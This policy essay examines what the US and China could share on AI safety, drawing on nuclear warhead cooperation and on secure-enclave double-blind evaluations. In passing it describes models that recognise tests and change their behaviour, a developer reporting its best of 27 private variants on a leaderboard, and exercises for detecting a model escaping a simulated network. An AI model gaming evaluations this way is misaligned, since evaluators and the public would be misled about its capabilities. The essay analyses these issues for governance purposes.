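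Kimmel's experts therefore favor a subject on which sharing tests could expose a lot of sensitive information. Both views can be right, because two governments may have good reason both to discuss biological weapons and how to test for the danger, and to withhold the contents of their tests from each other.

### Eight items, from a glossary to weights

Areas are too broad for an actual decision, so it helps to look at single items. These eight run roughly from least to most sensitive:

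| Item | What a rival could learn | What the sharer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Shared glossary | How the other side classifies dangers | Fewer misread warnings and agreements |
| Incident notice | That something failed, and what kind of flaw to look for | A rival that checks its own systems and is less likely to suspect an attack |
| Report on a shared template | How the failure happened and how the operator found it | Comparable reports in return |
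| General test method | How thoroughly the other side tests | Criticism of the method, and foreign results that are easier to interpret |
| Aggregate scores | How capable the other side's models are | A rival that is more likely to believe a warning or a reassurance |
| Safeguard design | How to build the safeguard, and perhaps how to get around it | Safer models on the rival's side |
| Dangerous-domain test questions | Some of what a weapon-builder needs to know | A second opinion on the questions |
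| Weights | Everything the model can do, with safeguards that the rival can remove | Very little that supervised access would not provide |

The order can change with the circumstances. An incident notice that describes an unpatched flaw in widely used software could do more damage than a rough test score.

The US and China have not settled even the basic vocabulary. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that after the September summit, the White House wrote of "SI", for "super intelligence", and said the leaders had agreed to use that wording, while the Chinese foreign ministry wrote of "AI". It also quotes an investor who asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash. Shared terms can also be ambiguous. In July, Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI, and Kimmel warns that such terms can refer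 to protecting users or to protecting domestic technology from foreign threats. Bengio and colleagues, whose contributors include researchers from both countries, wrote a short glossary, but it applies only to their own document.

Definitions also determine which events call for an incident notice. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports a proposal for notices about AI incidents that threaten national security. Depending on how the two sides interpret "threaten national security," an accident that harmed only one company might not qualify. The sender of a notice also has something to gain, because an American AI agent that got into Chinese infrastructure by accident could look like an American attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that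 an incident was not a deliberate attack. A prompt notice would help, but a real attacker could also send one.

A government can only share the incidents it knows about. No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo on how the US and China might control AI. The voluntary White House accord on superintelligence commits companies to find and fix safety problems, but not to notify regulators. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but it divides AI oversight among several agencies, and Delo reports that some lack the technical ability to do the job. A channel for sharing incidents might therefore go unused because neither government knows that an incident has happened.

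A template is the standard form for the fuller account that follows an initial incident notice. A blank template reveals nothing confidential, but a completed one may describe how a developer monitors its systems and what its staff missed. According to Bucknall and colleagues, rivals would have to agree on which types and sizes of incident to report, what information to include, and who should receive it. Existing incident databases rely on news articles, so completed reports could add events that never became public.

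Whether to share a general test method depends mainly on how much the rival already knows. Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations use some of the same methods as American and British ones, according to an analysis cited in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), so an American tester who explained those methods would reveal little. There is still a reason to share detailed methods privately rather than publish them. Some models can recognize when they are being tested and change their behavior, as Bengio and colleagues note, and a model might do this more easily if its training data included descriptions of the test.

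The sender can reduce the exposure from aggregate scores by rounding them. Instead of a number, a government could report only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold, such as the ability to break into a standard office network without help. But if it reports on every new model, the rival will eventually learn how fast the government's AI is improving.

Safeguard designs are harder to classify, because they range from general ideas to complete working systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that every country has an incentive to spread solutions to AI alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), just as the US shared information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. However, Guest and Williams note that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, seems to have also helped developers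 build models that can take in longer texts. They suggest sharing methods that do less to improve performance, such as detecting when a model is behaving abnormally or keeping several AI systems safe when they interact.

Sharing safeguards for open-weight models benefits the sharer unusually directly, because anyone can download a rival's model and misuse it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. They say that filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. A country that helped its rival's developers filter their data would therefore be protecting itself. It would still have to be careful with the details, because a precise list of what to filter out would also show weapon-builders what is useful. Sharing more complicated safeguards also requires close contact and a high degree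 of trust, according to a study of nuclear cases summarized in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

Rivals have almost no reason to exchange weights, but they could cooperate on protecting them. Bucknall and colleagues propose joint standards for securing weights, including ways for a third party to confirm that the protection is adequate without seeing the weights. Each developer would keep its specific security measures secret. The researchers cite nuclear safeguards inspections and international cryptography standards as precedents. Countries developed the cryptography standards together while keeping their own systems private.

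### Sharing a test's method but not its questions

A biological-weapons test shows how parties can separate the method from the questions. In a hypothetical example, a government wants to know whether a model would help untrained people trying to make such a weapon. Its testers recruit volunteers with no laboratory training and randomly assign them to two groups of 40. Both groups get the same written tasks, the same time limit and access to the internet. One group can also use the model, with its safeguards switched off. Experts then mark the answers without knowing which group they came from.

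The difference between the two groups' pass rates measures uplift, or how much the model helps. Bengio and colleagues include uplift studies among their research priorities for biological security.

The government could send its rival this whole description without revealing any questions, and the rival could find a serious fault in it. Suppose 20% of the volunteers would pass with the internet alone and 35% with the model. With 40 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that 15-point difference runs from about −4 to 34 points, so the testers could not rule out chance. With 160 in each group, it runs from about 5 to 25 points. The rival's statisticians could recommend larger groups without knowing anything about the tasks.

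Some parts of the method are safer to share than others. Bengio and colleagues say that an evaluation report should document the system version, the test environment, the tasks, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the result to a real danger. The government could probably share the test environment, the general criteria and most of the assumptions. It might withhold the system version to avoid revealing an unreleased model. It could say that the tasks involve planning and problem-solving, but it should not name the organisms or the steps, because naming them would show what its experts consider important in making a weapon.

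The elicitation procedure, meaning the instructions and tools that testers use to get the best performance from a model, needs particular care because a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own model. The government could describe the procedure in general terms, for example by saying that volunteers got two hours of training in how to question the model, without sharing the training materials.

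The exchange would leave out the questions, the marking guide and the volunteers' answers. It would also leave out the results for each question, because they would show where the model was most useful to someone making a weapon.

The drawback is that the rival cannot judge the questions. The model will look harmless if the answers are easy to find online, because most people in both groups will pass, or if the tasks are far too hard, because almost everyone will fail. The government could describe how it checked for these problems, but the rival would have to take its word for it.

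The two sides could at least check that they are applying the method in the same way. They could agree on a set of harmless tasks, such as working out why batches of yogurt keep failing to set, and each run the full procedure with the same open-weight model. If the groups were large enough and one side found an uplift of 5 points while the other found 30, they would know that they were recruiting, training or marking differently, and could look for the cause without discussing weapons.

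This would still not show whether the real questions were good. A partner could learn a little more by running its own models on the questions without seeing the questions themselves. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of secure test environments that keep the test data private. If a weak model and a much stronger one got the same score, the partner would have reason to doubt the questions.

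## Building a channel between specialists

A government can send a rival a written test method without anyone meeting. Helping the rival make the method work on its own systems is harder, because much of what testers know is unwritten, and some of the rest concerns systems that neither side wants to describe. Ding (2024) argues in *Keep your enemies safer* that a similar difficulty helped decide which nuclear safety technologies the United States shared with other countries.

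### Simple devices and complex ones

Earlier studies explained these decisions mainly by the giver's motives. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the technology matters too. One side can share a simple safety device just by describing the idea. Early permissive action links (PALs), for example, were simple electro-mechanical locks. An engineer who hears that a rival uses such locks can work out how to make one without either side showing the other a weapon.

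A complex device has to fit the weapon it protects. If designers build a lock into a warhead's electronics so that a thief cannot cut it off, the people fitting it need to know how the lock and the warhead affect each other. Part of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people pass it on by working together and cannot fully write it down. The experts therefore have to talk at length, and one of them might reveal too much. According to Ding, they can do this only if they trust each other, and that trust comes from strong technical cooperation.

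Ding tests the theory on four cases, using 20 interviews and archival records:

| Recipient | Technology | Contact between specialists | What the US did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Simple | Weak | Shared |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Weak | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Weak | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Strong | Shared |

No case combines simple technology with strong contact, but such a case would add little because the theory predicts sharing there anyway. The claim about trust depends on the three cases involving complex technology.

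### Locks for the Soviet Union and Pakistan

In 1962 and 1963, American officials passed the idea of early PALs to the Soviet Union through a public speech, a briefing, and a meeting of Pugwash, a series of conferences where scientists from rival countries talk privately. The speech let the US publicize the idea without singling out an enemy to receive it. The private meetings gave the Soviet side a chance to ask questions.

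None of this required weapon designers from the two countries to work together, and the Soviet Union still had to design and build any locks itself. The designers could hardly have collaborated at the time. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) quotes Evgeny Avrorin, a scientist at a Russian weapons institute, as saying that the two countries' weapons laboratories had no direct contact before their later joint work.

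Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. From about 2001 to 2007, the US gave it almost $100 million of basic security help but withheld the warhead locks known as PALs, as David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in 2007. Some influential Americans favored sharing the locks too. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said that anyone who joined the nuclear club, such as Pakistan, should get help with PALs. But fitting a lock inside a warhead is hard without discussing both, and each side feared exposing its secrets. Pakistan also feared that an American lock might contain a hidden kill switch that would let the US disable the weapons.

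In one respect Pakistan is better evidence for the theory than the table as a whole, because the same two governments dealt with both kinds of help in overlapping periods, and Pakistan received only the simple kind. But the law could also explain the difference. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognize Pakistan as a nuclear power, so it forbids the US to help Pakistan make nuclear weapons. Providing a lock that goes inside a warhead is much closer to such help than providing basic security equipment.

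### From a joint nuclear test to a warhead exchange

American and Soviet weapons scientists began to work together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which they measured nuclear explosions at both countries' test sites. One of their methods was to estimate the size of an explosion from how fast its shock wave crushed a cable buried nearby. The Soviet side worried that the cables would also pick up electromagnetic signals carrying sensitive information, and at first found it difficult to explain this worry without giving away the secret. Then the scientists found that they could filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which they did not need for the measurement. Avrorin said that the two sides learned to work at the edge of classified subjects, and that he considered the trust they gained the most important result.

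In 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up, the scientists took on the much less sensitive job of working on a container for moving and storing the plutonium cores of warheads. The container had to withstand impact and fire. Rady Ilkaev, the main Russian contact for the project, said that a meeting that year at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, succeeded because the topic was easy to understand and completely unclassified. In December, the Russian visitors asked for a side meeting about taking warheads apart. They said the work was on schedule but that some problems might slow it. Ilkaev added that any cooperation in such a sensitive area would need careful management.

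The two governments took another two years to sign an agreement. In the meantime, the American laboratories ran their own program, with permission from the State and Energy Departments but very little money. Six Americans met about 30 Russians in Yekaterinburg in July 1993. They agreed to hold workshops on risk assessment and transport security, and thought a glossary would be useful. By the end of September the program had 40 projects under way, worth $500,000 in total.

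Rodion Voznyuk, who worked at the same institute as Avrorin, said the early workshops also showed Russian security staff that scientists could talk without breaking the rules. Formal negotiations opened in February 1994 and took only three rounds. The two sides signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement that December.

The exchange had a steering committee and three working groups, each with one American and one Russian chair. German Smirnov, who co-chaired the group on storage and transport, said it could move forward more easily because it dealt with the least sensitive issues. The group delivered railway cars, protective equipment and tools for emergency teams to Russia.

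The safety of dismantling warheads, the subject that had started the collaboration, took much longer. The two sides held their only workshop on it in June 2000, seven and a half years after the Russians had raised it. There, American specialists described a solvent for removing explosives that had stuck to other warhead parts. The Russians said that the US "has given us a gift", so they had presumably been struggling with the same problem.

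A project to monitor stored warheads went further. Russian institutes and companies designed a system called AMIS, which checks the condition of a warhead inside its container, while Sandia developed its own system, T-1. Each side then tested the other's system, and they found that both worked and did similar jobs. In a follow-on project called TOBOS, specialists from the laboratories and military agencies of both countries tried AMIS in storage, on a road vehicle and on a train, at a Russian Defense Ministry research center in St. Petersburg. Work then began on using some of the technology at the ministry's own facilities. Because Russian engineers had designed AMIS, Russia did not have to install an American device that might have had hidden functions next to its warheads.

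### How well the theory holds up

Four cases cannot establish much. If contact made no difference and exactly one of the three complex cases was going to end in sharing anyway, there would still be a one-in-three chance that it was the case with strong contact. The labels are also open to dispute. For instance, contact with China counts as weak, although *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how American and Chinese nuclear scientists had been visiting each other since the 1970s. The argument therefore has to rely mostly on what happened within each case.

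The collapse of the Soviet Union is an obvious rival explanation for the Russian case. Russia suddenly had many warheads to move and dismantle, and very little money. Yuri Barmakov, who directed the Russian institute that worked most closely with Sandia, said in Hecker's roundtable that his side's first motives were curiosity and money, and that even modest contracts helped a great deal. But Voznyuk said economic reasons were not the main driver. A colleague at another institute pointed to the danger, unthinkable in Soviet times, that a terrorist might come from inside the weapons complex.

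Some of the pressure to cooperate predated the Soviet collapse. Ilkaev said that the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident had convinced most Russian weapons specialists that they needed better technical safety measures and could not rely on rules alone. The joint nuclear tests also came three years before the Soviet Union ended. This supports Ding, because trust began to form before the collapse. But the collapse is probably a large reason why two former enemies allowed so much cooperation so quickly, and neither the US nor China is in a comparable position today.

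It is also possible that trust is mostly a result of cooperation. Paul White of Los Alamos described it as both a result and a cause, saying that it grew out of repeated encounters and then made more ambitious programs possible. If governments decide to cooperate first and their scientists come to trust each other afterwards, every successful case will include scientists who trust each other, whether or not their trust contributed to the success. The events of 1993 count against the extreme version of this view, since the laboratories were running dozens of projects before their governments had an agreement. Still, the laboratories had official permission, and Ilkaev attributed the speed of the work partly to approval from the top leaders of both countries.

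Much of this evidence comes from people who spent years on the exchange and have reason to think well of it. *The Human Dimension* (Kassianova and Hecker, 2023) calls personal relationships and trust integral to the laboratories' cooperation, but Hecker directed Los Alamos when that cooperation began.

Trust between scientists did not override politics. After a meeting between ministers, the Russians believed the US would supply them with modern high-speed computers. A senior Energy Department official tried to arrange it, but the State and Commerce Departments blocked the transfer, and the matter soured relations for years. By 2003, funding and the list of permitted topics were shrinking. Eventually the specialists met only once a year to present papers.

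The Stanley Foundation's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation*, which summarizes an October 2014 meeting of experts, describes how the wider security program wound down. In 2013 a narrower agreement replaced the one that had covered most of the work. The new agreement left out the Russian Defense Ministry, so all cooperation on warhead security ended. After 2014 Russia declined American help, even though experts at its nuclear sites still wanted to cooperate. The experts at the meeting also concluded that trust between experts was indispensable. Both findings can be true if trust is usually necessary for sharing complex safety technology but is never enough.

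RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies this history to AI and suggests that later cooperation might depend on contact between experts now. Its example is PALs, but the warhead exchange supports the point better, because by Ding's account the early PALs needed very little contact.

### Steps for an AI channel

If Ding is even partly right, governments that wait for an emergency before introducing their AI specialists to each other will be able to share only simple things. They could start earlier and copy several features of the warhead exchange.

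The first is a low-sensitivity task. RAND suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters altogether and discuss risk-management protocols or incident reporting. This would limit leaks, but specialists who only discuss documents will not learn much about how the other side solves problems. The plutonium container was a better first task in this respect because it was unclassified but still required real engineering.

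An AI equivalent might use an open-weight model. Each team could put the model in an imitation office network like the one described earlier, with a deliberate gap in the barrier around it, and work out how to notice quickly when the model gets out. The teams could then compare practical results without exposing models of their own. Security officials from both sides could watch, as they did in Russia, and hear what their specialists said.

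The same people would need to stay on the project for years. The National Research Council's *Scientific and Technical Cooperation* (2005), written by a joint American and Russian committee, reports that Russian experts thought the high turnover of American staff was putting programs at risk. American scientists called the work "numbingly bureaucratic" and left as soon as they could, taking their working relationships with them. The committee recommended giving scientists on both sides more freedom to choose and change their projects. AI specialists have plenty of other job offers, so they would probably leave even sooner if the work consisted mainly of forms and briefings.

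The National Research Council also recommends keeping some longer-term research going alongside practical projects, so that the relationship continues when a project ends. Unofficial meetings can also help keep a relationship going. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that helped host one such meeting, reports that American and Chinese nuclear security experts met outside Beijing in July 2026, although competition between their governments had derailed the official talks.

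Specialists may not be able to settle their vocabulary before they start working together. After about 20 years of nuclear security work, Americans and Russians still meant different things by "sustainability", according to a participant in the Stanley Foundation's meeting. The Russians meant repairs, spare parts and replacement equipment, which the US paid for, while the Americans were thinking more of staff and procedures that would keep improving security. A glossary written at the start might well have missed this, because both sides thought they understood the word. AI specialists could have the same trouble with a word like "contained". One team might use it for a model with no internet connection, and another for a model with a filtered connection. They would be more likely to discover the difference by running a test together and getting different results.

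Joint troubleshooting is probably the best way to pass on tacit knowledge without handing over secrets. The problem with the cables in 1988 forced both sides to think about what the measurement required. For AI, an organizer could plant a fault in a test and ask both teams to find it. For example, the clock in a simulated network could run fast, so that passwords expire too early and a capable model looks incompetent. Each team would then explain how it had noticed the fault, what it had checked first and what had misled it. People tend to leave these details out of a written method, and the details reveal little about how capable either side's models are.

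Each side should also build its own version of anything it installs. The two governments could agree on what a monitoring program must detect, write separate programs, and test each other's in a neutral setting, as the American and Russian laboratories did with their warhead monitors. This would avoid the suspicion of a kill switch that arose in Pakistan.

It would also keep the exchange from turning into aid. Under the warhead agreement, Russia was to pay a share, but its finances in the 1990s mostly prevented this. Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF, a Russian weapons institute, said that the inequality troubled the relationship throughout. The US and China can each afford to pay for their own work.

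### How far software fits the pattern

The US could send Russia a railway car without teaching anyone there how to make one, but whoever receives a program can immediately copy it and pass it on. Some complicated safety tools can therefore be shared without personal contact. For example, anyone can download Inspect, the British testing software.

For software, then, complexity in Ding's sense depends more on how far the recipient has to adapt a program to its own secret systems than on how long or intricate the program is. In a hypothetical case, a monitoring program reads every command that a developer's AI agents issue and wrongly flags one harmless command in 1,000. If the agents issue a million commands a day, the staff will get about 1,000 false alarms daily. They have to learn which kinds they can safely ignore by reading alarms for months and getting to know how their own agents normally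 behave.

A rival could copy this program in seconds and still not know how to set it up for its own agents. If it asked the original developer for help, the people helping would want to see what the rival's agents do all day. Helping to fit a lock inside somebody else's warhead raises a very similar problem. One participant in the Stanley Foundation's meeting estimated that effective nuclear security is 80% culture and 20% equipment. Nobody has measured the split for AI, but copying the program would give the rival only the equipment.

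Easy copying also makes mistakes more damaging. A programmer who sends the wrong folder can give away a complete working system, while a scientist who said too much at a warhead workshop gave away only a fact or two. AI specialists may therefore have to exchange descriptions and trial results for some time before sharing any code, even when the code would be more useful.

Recipients should fear a kill switch somewhat less because they can read a program's source code, but some fear would remain, since a skilled programmer can hide a flaw in code that looks harmless. If the safety tool is itself a trained model, nobody can yet tell for certain from its weights how it will behave.

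AI specialists have one advantage over the weapons scientists of the 1980s, who started with no contact, because Chinese and American researchers already write safety papers together. However, researchers who publish academic papers are often not the people who run tests inside a company or government agency, so the most relevant specialists may still not know each other.

AI specialists would have much less time to get acquainted than the weapons specialists did. The weapons laboratories could spend seven and a half years working up to a workshop on dismantlement because the warheads were old and changed very little in that time. An AI developer would replace its models several times over such a period, and much of the know-how about any one model would go out of date. An AI channel would therefore have to reach difficult subjects far sooner, or stay with simple ones that need less trust,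 such as incident notices.

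## Protecting secrets during a joint test

Testing a real model on real questions is one of the difficult parts of collaboration. Suppose a government institute has written 200 hacking tasks, and a developer in another country has an unreleased model. The developer will not hand over the weights, and the institute will not show the tasks, but both have to trust the score. The institute may suspect that the developer substituted a less dangerous model, and the developer may suspect that the institute marked harmless answers as dangerous.

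Until recently, one side in a joint test had to reveal its secrets to the other. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the choice as one between handing over the questions and handing over the weights. In practice, the tester usually took the risk. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside tester that has received a leading model's weights in readable form so that it could keep its test secret.

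### Five ways to run the test

There are at least five ways to bring the model and the questions together, and they differ mainly in what each side has to trust:

| Arrangement | What the tester has to trust | What the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access without logging | That the developer keeps no copy of the questions and runs the model it named | That the tester reports the score honestly and does not train on the answers |
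| Testers on the developer's premises | That the developer's machines hold no hidden recorder and run the model it named | That the visitors take nothing away and report the score honestly |
| Neutral third party | That the third party guards the questions and reports honestly | That the third party guards the weights and reports honestly |
| Secure enclave | The chip maker, the cloud company and the program | The chip maker, the cloud company and the program |
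| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the software, and the developer's silence about the questions | The mathematics and the software |

The tester usually queries the model remotely, and the developer promises not to log the questions. Trask and colleagues, who include Google staff, say that such promises and contracts have long kept test questions confidential but cannot rule out accidents. For example, an engineer might switch on a debugging tool that stores traffic, and another team might later add the stored text to a training set. The tester also has no independent way to tell which model is answering.

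Testing on the developer's premises gives the testers some assurance that the developer won't keep their tasks. They can bring the tasks themselves, watch them run on an isolated machine, and see its disks destroyed afterwards. But the developer chose the machine and could have hidden a recorder in it. The developer also takes a risk, because a rival's specialists in the building may overhear how its engineers work.

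If both sides give their secrets to a neutral third party, the risk moves to that party. An organization that held several developers' weights would be an obvious target for thieves, and two rival governments may not find one they both consider neutral.

A dispute over FrontierMath shows that neutrality can be hard to judge even when the only secret is a set of questions. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organization, uses to compare models from different developers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to nearly all the solutions. The exception was a set of 50, still in preparation, for which OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that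 an AI company was paying. Epoch AI could have told them that, but it needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, which it received before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

OpenAI got many of the problems and solutions before that announcement, under a verbal agreement not to train on them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Neither account gives evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check. The set of 50 is only a partial remedy, because a developer that has the problems can pay its own mathematicians to solve them. Epoch AI now states alongside its results that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the collection.

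A secure enclave can replace the third party. It is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. Both sides send in their secrets, and only the agreed result comes out.

The developer can run the model itself and attach a cryptographic proof that one particular model produced the answers. The tester can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. However, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method as orders of magnitude slower than the paper's own approach, which uses enclaves. The proof also protects only the weights, since the developer has to read the questions to run the model on them. Hiding the questions too would require running the model on encrypted text, which is currently far too slow for large models.

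For now, an enclave is the only practical arrangement of the five that can hide both secrets without either side having to trust the other or a third party's staff.

### An enclave run from start to finish

An enclave run depends on fingerprints, which cryptographers call hashes. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights gives a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the weights. The run also depends on attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which program ran in an enclave. Combining the procedures of Schnabl and colleagues and Trask and colleagues, a test of the 200 hacking tasks could go as follows:

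1. The two sides agree on the program that will put the tasks to the model and mark the answers, and on exactly what it will release. Each side then gives the other the fingerprint of its own secret file. From this point neither can substitute a different model or a different test without the other noticing.
2. One side starts the enclave, probably on a rented cloud computer. As each layer of software loads, the system records its fingerprint, and the chip signs the list with a secret key that depends on numbers burned into it at the factory. Each side supplies a fresh random number for the signed statement to include, so that nobody can pass off an old one as new. Each side then compares the fingerprints with those it got by building the same software from public source code.
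3. If everything matches, each side encrypts its file so that only this enclave can open it, and uploads it. The program checks both files against the fingerprints from the first step and runs the test in a compartment with no outside connection.
4. The enclave releases the agreed output, such as "12 out of 200", with a signature that ties the number to the fingerprints of the model, the tasks and the program.
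5. The enclave shuts down. The key that encrypted its memory existed only inside the chip while the enclave was running, so anything left in memory is unreadable.

The side that starts the enclave can switch it off at any time but has no other advantage over its partner.

The first step is difficult because the program itself may be secret. A developer's software for running its model contains valuable engineering, and a tester may want to hide how it marks answers. But neither side can safely approve code it has not read, because the code might copy that side's file and send it out.

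Trask and colleagues suggest blacking out the secret parts of the code and having the enclave check that they use only operations on an approved list. These are basic operations from public software libraries, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none of them can send data anywhere. The tester then knows that the hidden code cannot leak the tasks, even without knowing what it computes.

### Trials from 2024 to 2026

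OpenMined, which makes the PySyft software for such computations, ran an early trial in 2024 with staff of UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the partners used stand-ins for their real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions replaced the institute's test. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and preparing and approving the computation took the rest.

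Schnabl and colleagues measured what an enclave costs. They ran Llama-3.1, an open-weight model with eight billion weights, on 500 prompts from each of three public tests. Their enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs such models, so they compared it with an ordinary processor and with a GPU:

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
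| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Rate of toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

A token is a word or a piece of one. Running the test on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU made it 21.7 times as expensive, which is the paper's headline figure. The enclave roughly doubled that, to about 48 times the GPU price. Accuracy was lower mainly because the researchers had to compress the model to fit the enclave's memory.

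This would be tolerable for short questions. Generating 200 answers of 500 tokens each would take the enclave about 15 hours and cost about $5.80. It would be much less practical for hacking tasks, because a model may work on one for hours. At a million tokens per task, 200 tasks would take the same enclave more than three years.

Enclaves that include a GPU should be much faster, but estimates of the slowdown they cause differ widely. Schnabl and colleagues expect a finished system to still have an overhead of around five times. Trask and colleagues cite a figure of less than 5% from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which makes the chips. Neither figure comes from a measured test of a large model.

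In August 2026, Google announced that it had taken part in the first trials with real secrets on both sides. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google does not publish. In one trial, AVERI, an AI verification institute, tested it with prompts that no model had ever processed. The prompts came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons. In the other trial, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

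These trials show that a large company's lawyers and security staff can accept such an arrangement. They are weaker evidence of how well it works, because Trask and colleagues give no scores, costs or running times. AVERI's staff also received more than a single number, since they decrypted the model's responses and marked them themselves. This makes the score easier to trust, but it gives the tester a lot of the model's text.

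Trask and colleagues also admit to several gaps. Google's software for running Gemini relies on private code that would have taken too much work to replace with public code, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google had inspected. Outsiders also could not exactly reproduce every build of the operating system, and the trial relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation.

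The last gap matters because an enclave's protection depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding against the user. Here the cloud company, Google, was also the developer being tested. AVERI's prompts were probably much safer than they would have been over an ordinary connection, but their secrecy still depended partly on Google's honesty.

This problem would be worse between two governments. American companies supplied the enclave technology in all three projects, so Chinese testers would have to trust keys that the US government might be able to obtain. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties can repeat a test on different makers' chips, so that each can believe the result from the chip it trusts. Repeating the test doesn't protect the secrets, though, because a single compromised chip can leak everything in it. Bucknall and colleagues propose that rivals work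 together to develop verifiable audits, whose reported results others can confirm. An enclave that both governments trusted would probably need a chip that both had helped design or could inspect.

### How much a score gives away

Even a perfect enclave reveals whatever the parties have agreed to release, so they have to choose the output carefully. Suppose the model completes 12 of the 200 hacking tasks, which is 6%. With so few successes, the true rate could be quite different. One standard way to estimate the range is the Wilson interval:

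(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.06, n is the number of tasks, 200, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. If the two sides had agreed to treat 10% as dangerous, this test would not quite rule out a dangerous model.

The information in a result can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The total number of completed tasks can be any of 201 values, from 0 to 200, so releasing it reveals at most log₂(201), or about 7.7 bits. A list of which tasks the model completed reveals up to 200 bits, one for each task. If the partner already knows that there were 12 successes, learning which 12 adds about 62 bits. A tester who knows the tasks can use that list to identify the model's strengths.

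Repeated runs add to the leak. Ten totals could reveal up to 76 bits, and by the 27th the upper limit has passed 200 bits, enough in principle to reconstruct the whole list of results. Two totals can be enough to reveal the result of one task. If a run of all 200 tasks gives 12 successes and a second run without task 57 gives 11, then the model must have completed task 57, assuming that it performs the same way each time. The number of bits therefore limits how much a partner can learn, but even a small amount of information may be useful.

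The parties can prevent this trick by fixing the full set of tasks and the number of runs in advance. They can also release less information, such as only whether the model scored below 10%. That reveals just one bit, but in this example it would hide that the interval extends past 10%.

A developer can also misuse repeated runs by reporting only the most flattering one. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that one leading developer had tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. Suppose a developer did the same with 27 equally capable models, each with a true rate of 6% on the hacking tasks. The lowest of the 27 scores would typically be about 6 out of 200, so the developer could report 3%. Publishing every signed result in a shared log would expose this.

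### Information barriers for warheads

Arms inspectors faced a similar problem long before enclaves existed. To confirm that an object is a real warhead, they have to measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement reveals the design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device or procedure that measures something secret and shows only an agreed result, such as a green or red light.

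*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains why such devices are hard to accept. The country that owns the warhead has to be sure that the device does not leak secrets, and the inspectors have to be sure that the light reflects a genuine measurement, even though the owner will probably have had the device before the inspection. More complicated electronics make both checks harder. Attestation is meant to solve the inspectors' half of this problem for software.

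The Trilateral Initiative was the most ambitious attempt to use information barriers. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* describes how the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked from 1996 to 2002 on a system for placing classified forms of weapons material under the agency's inspection. The equipment was to confirm only that an object contained plutonium, that the plutonium exceeded a certain mass, and that its mix of isotopes was within limits.

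The specialists had to calibrate the equipment with unclassified materials that might be quite unlike the real ones. The AI trials also started with stand-ins, because partners can examine a harmless model and test together before either puts anything secret into the machine.

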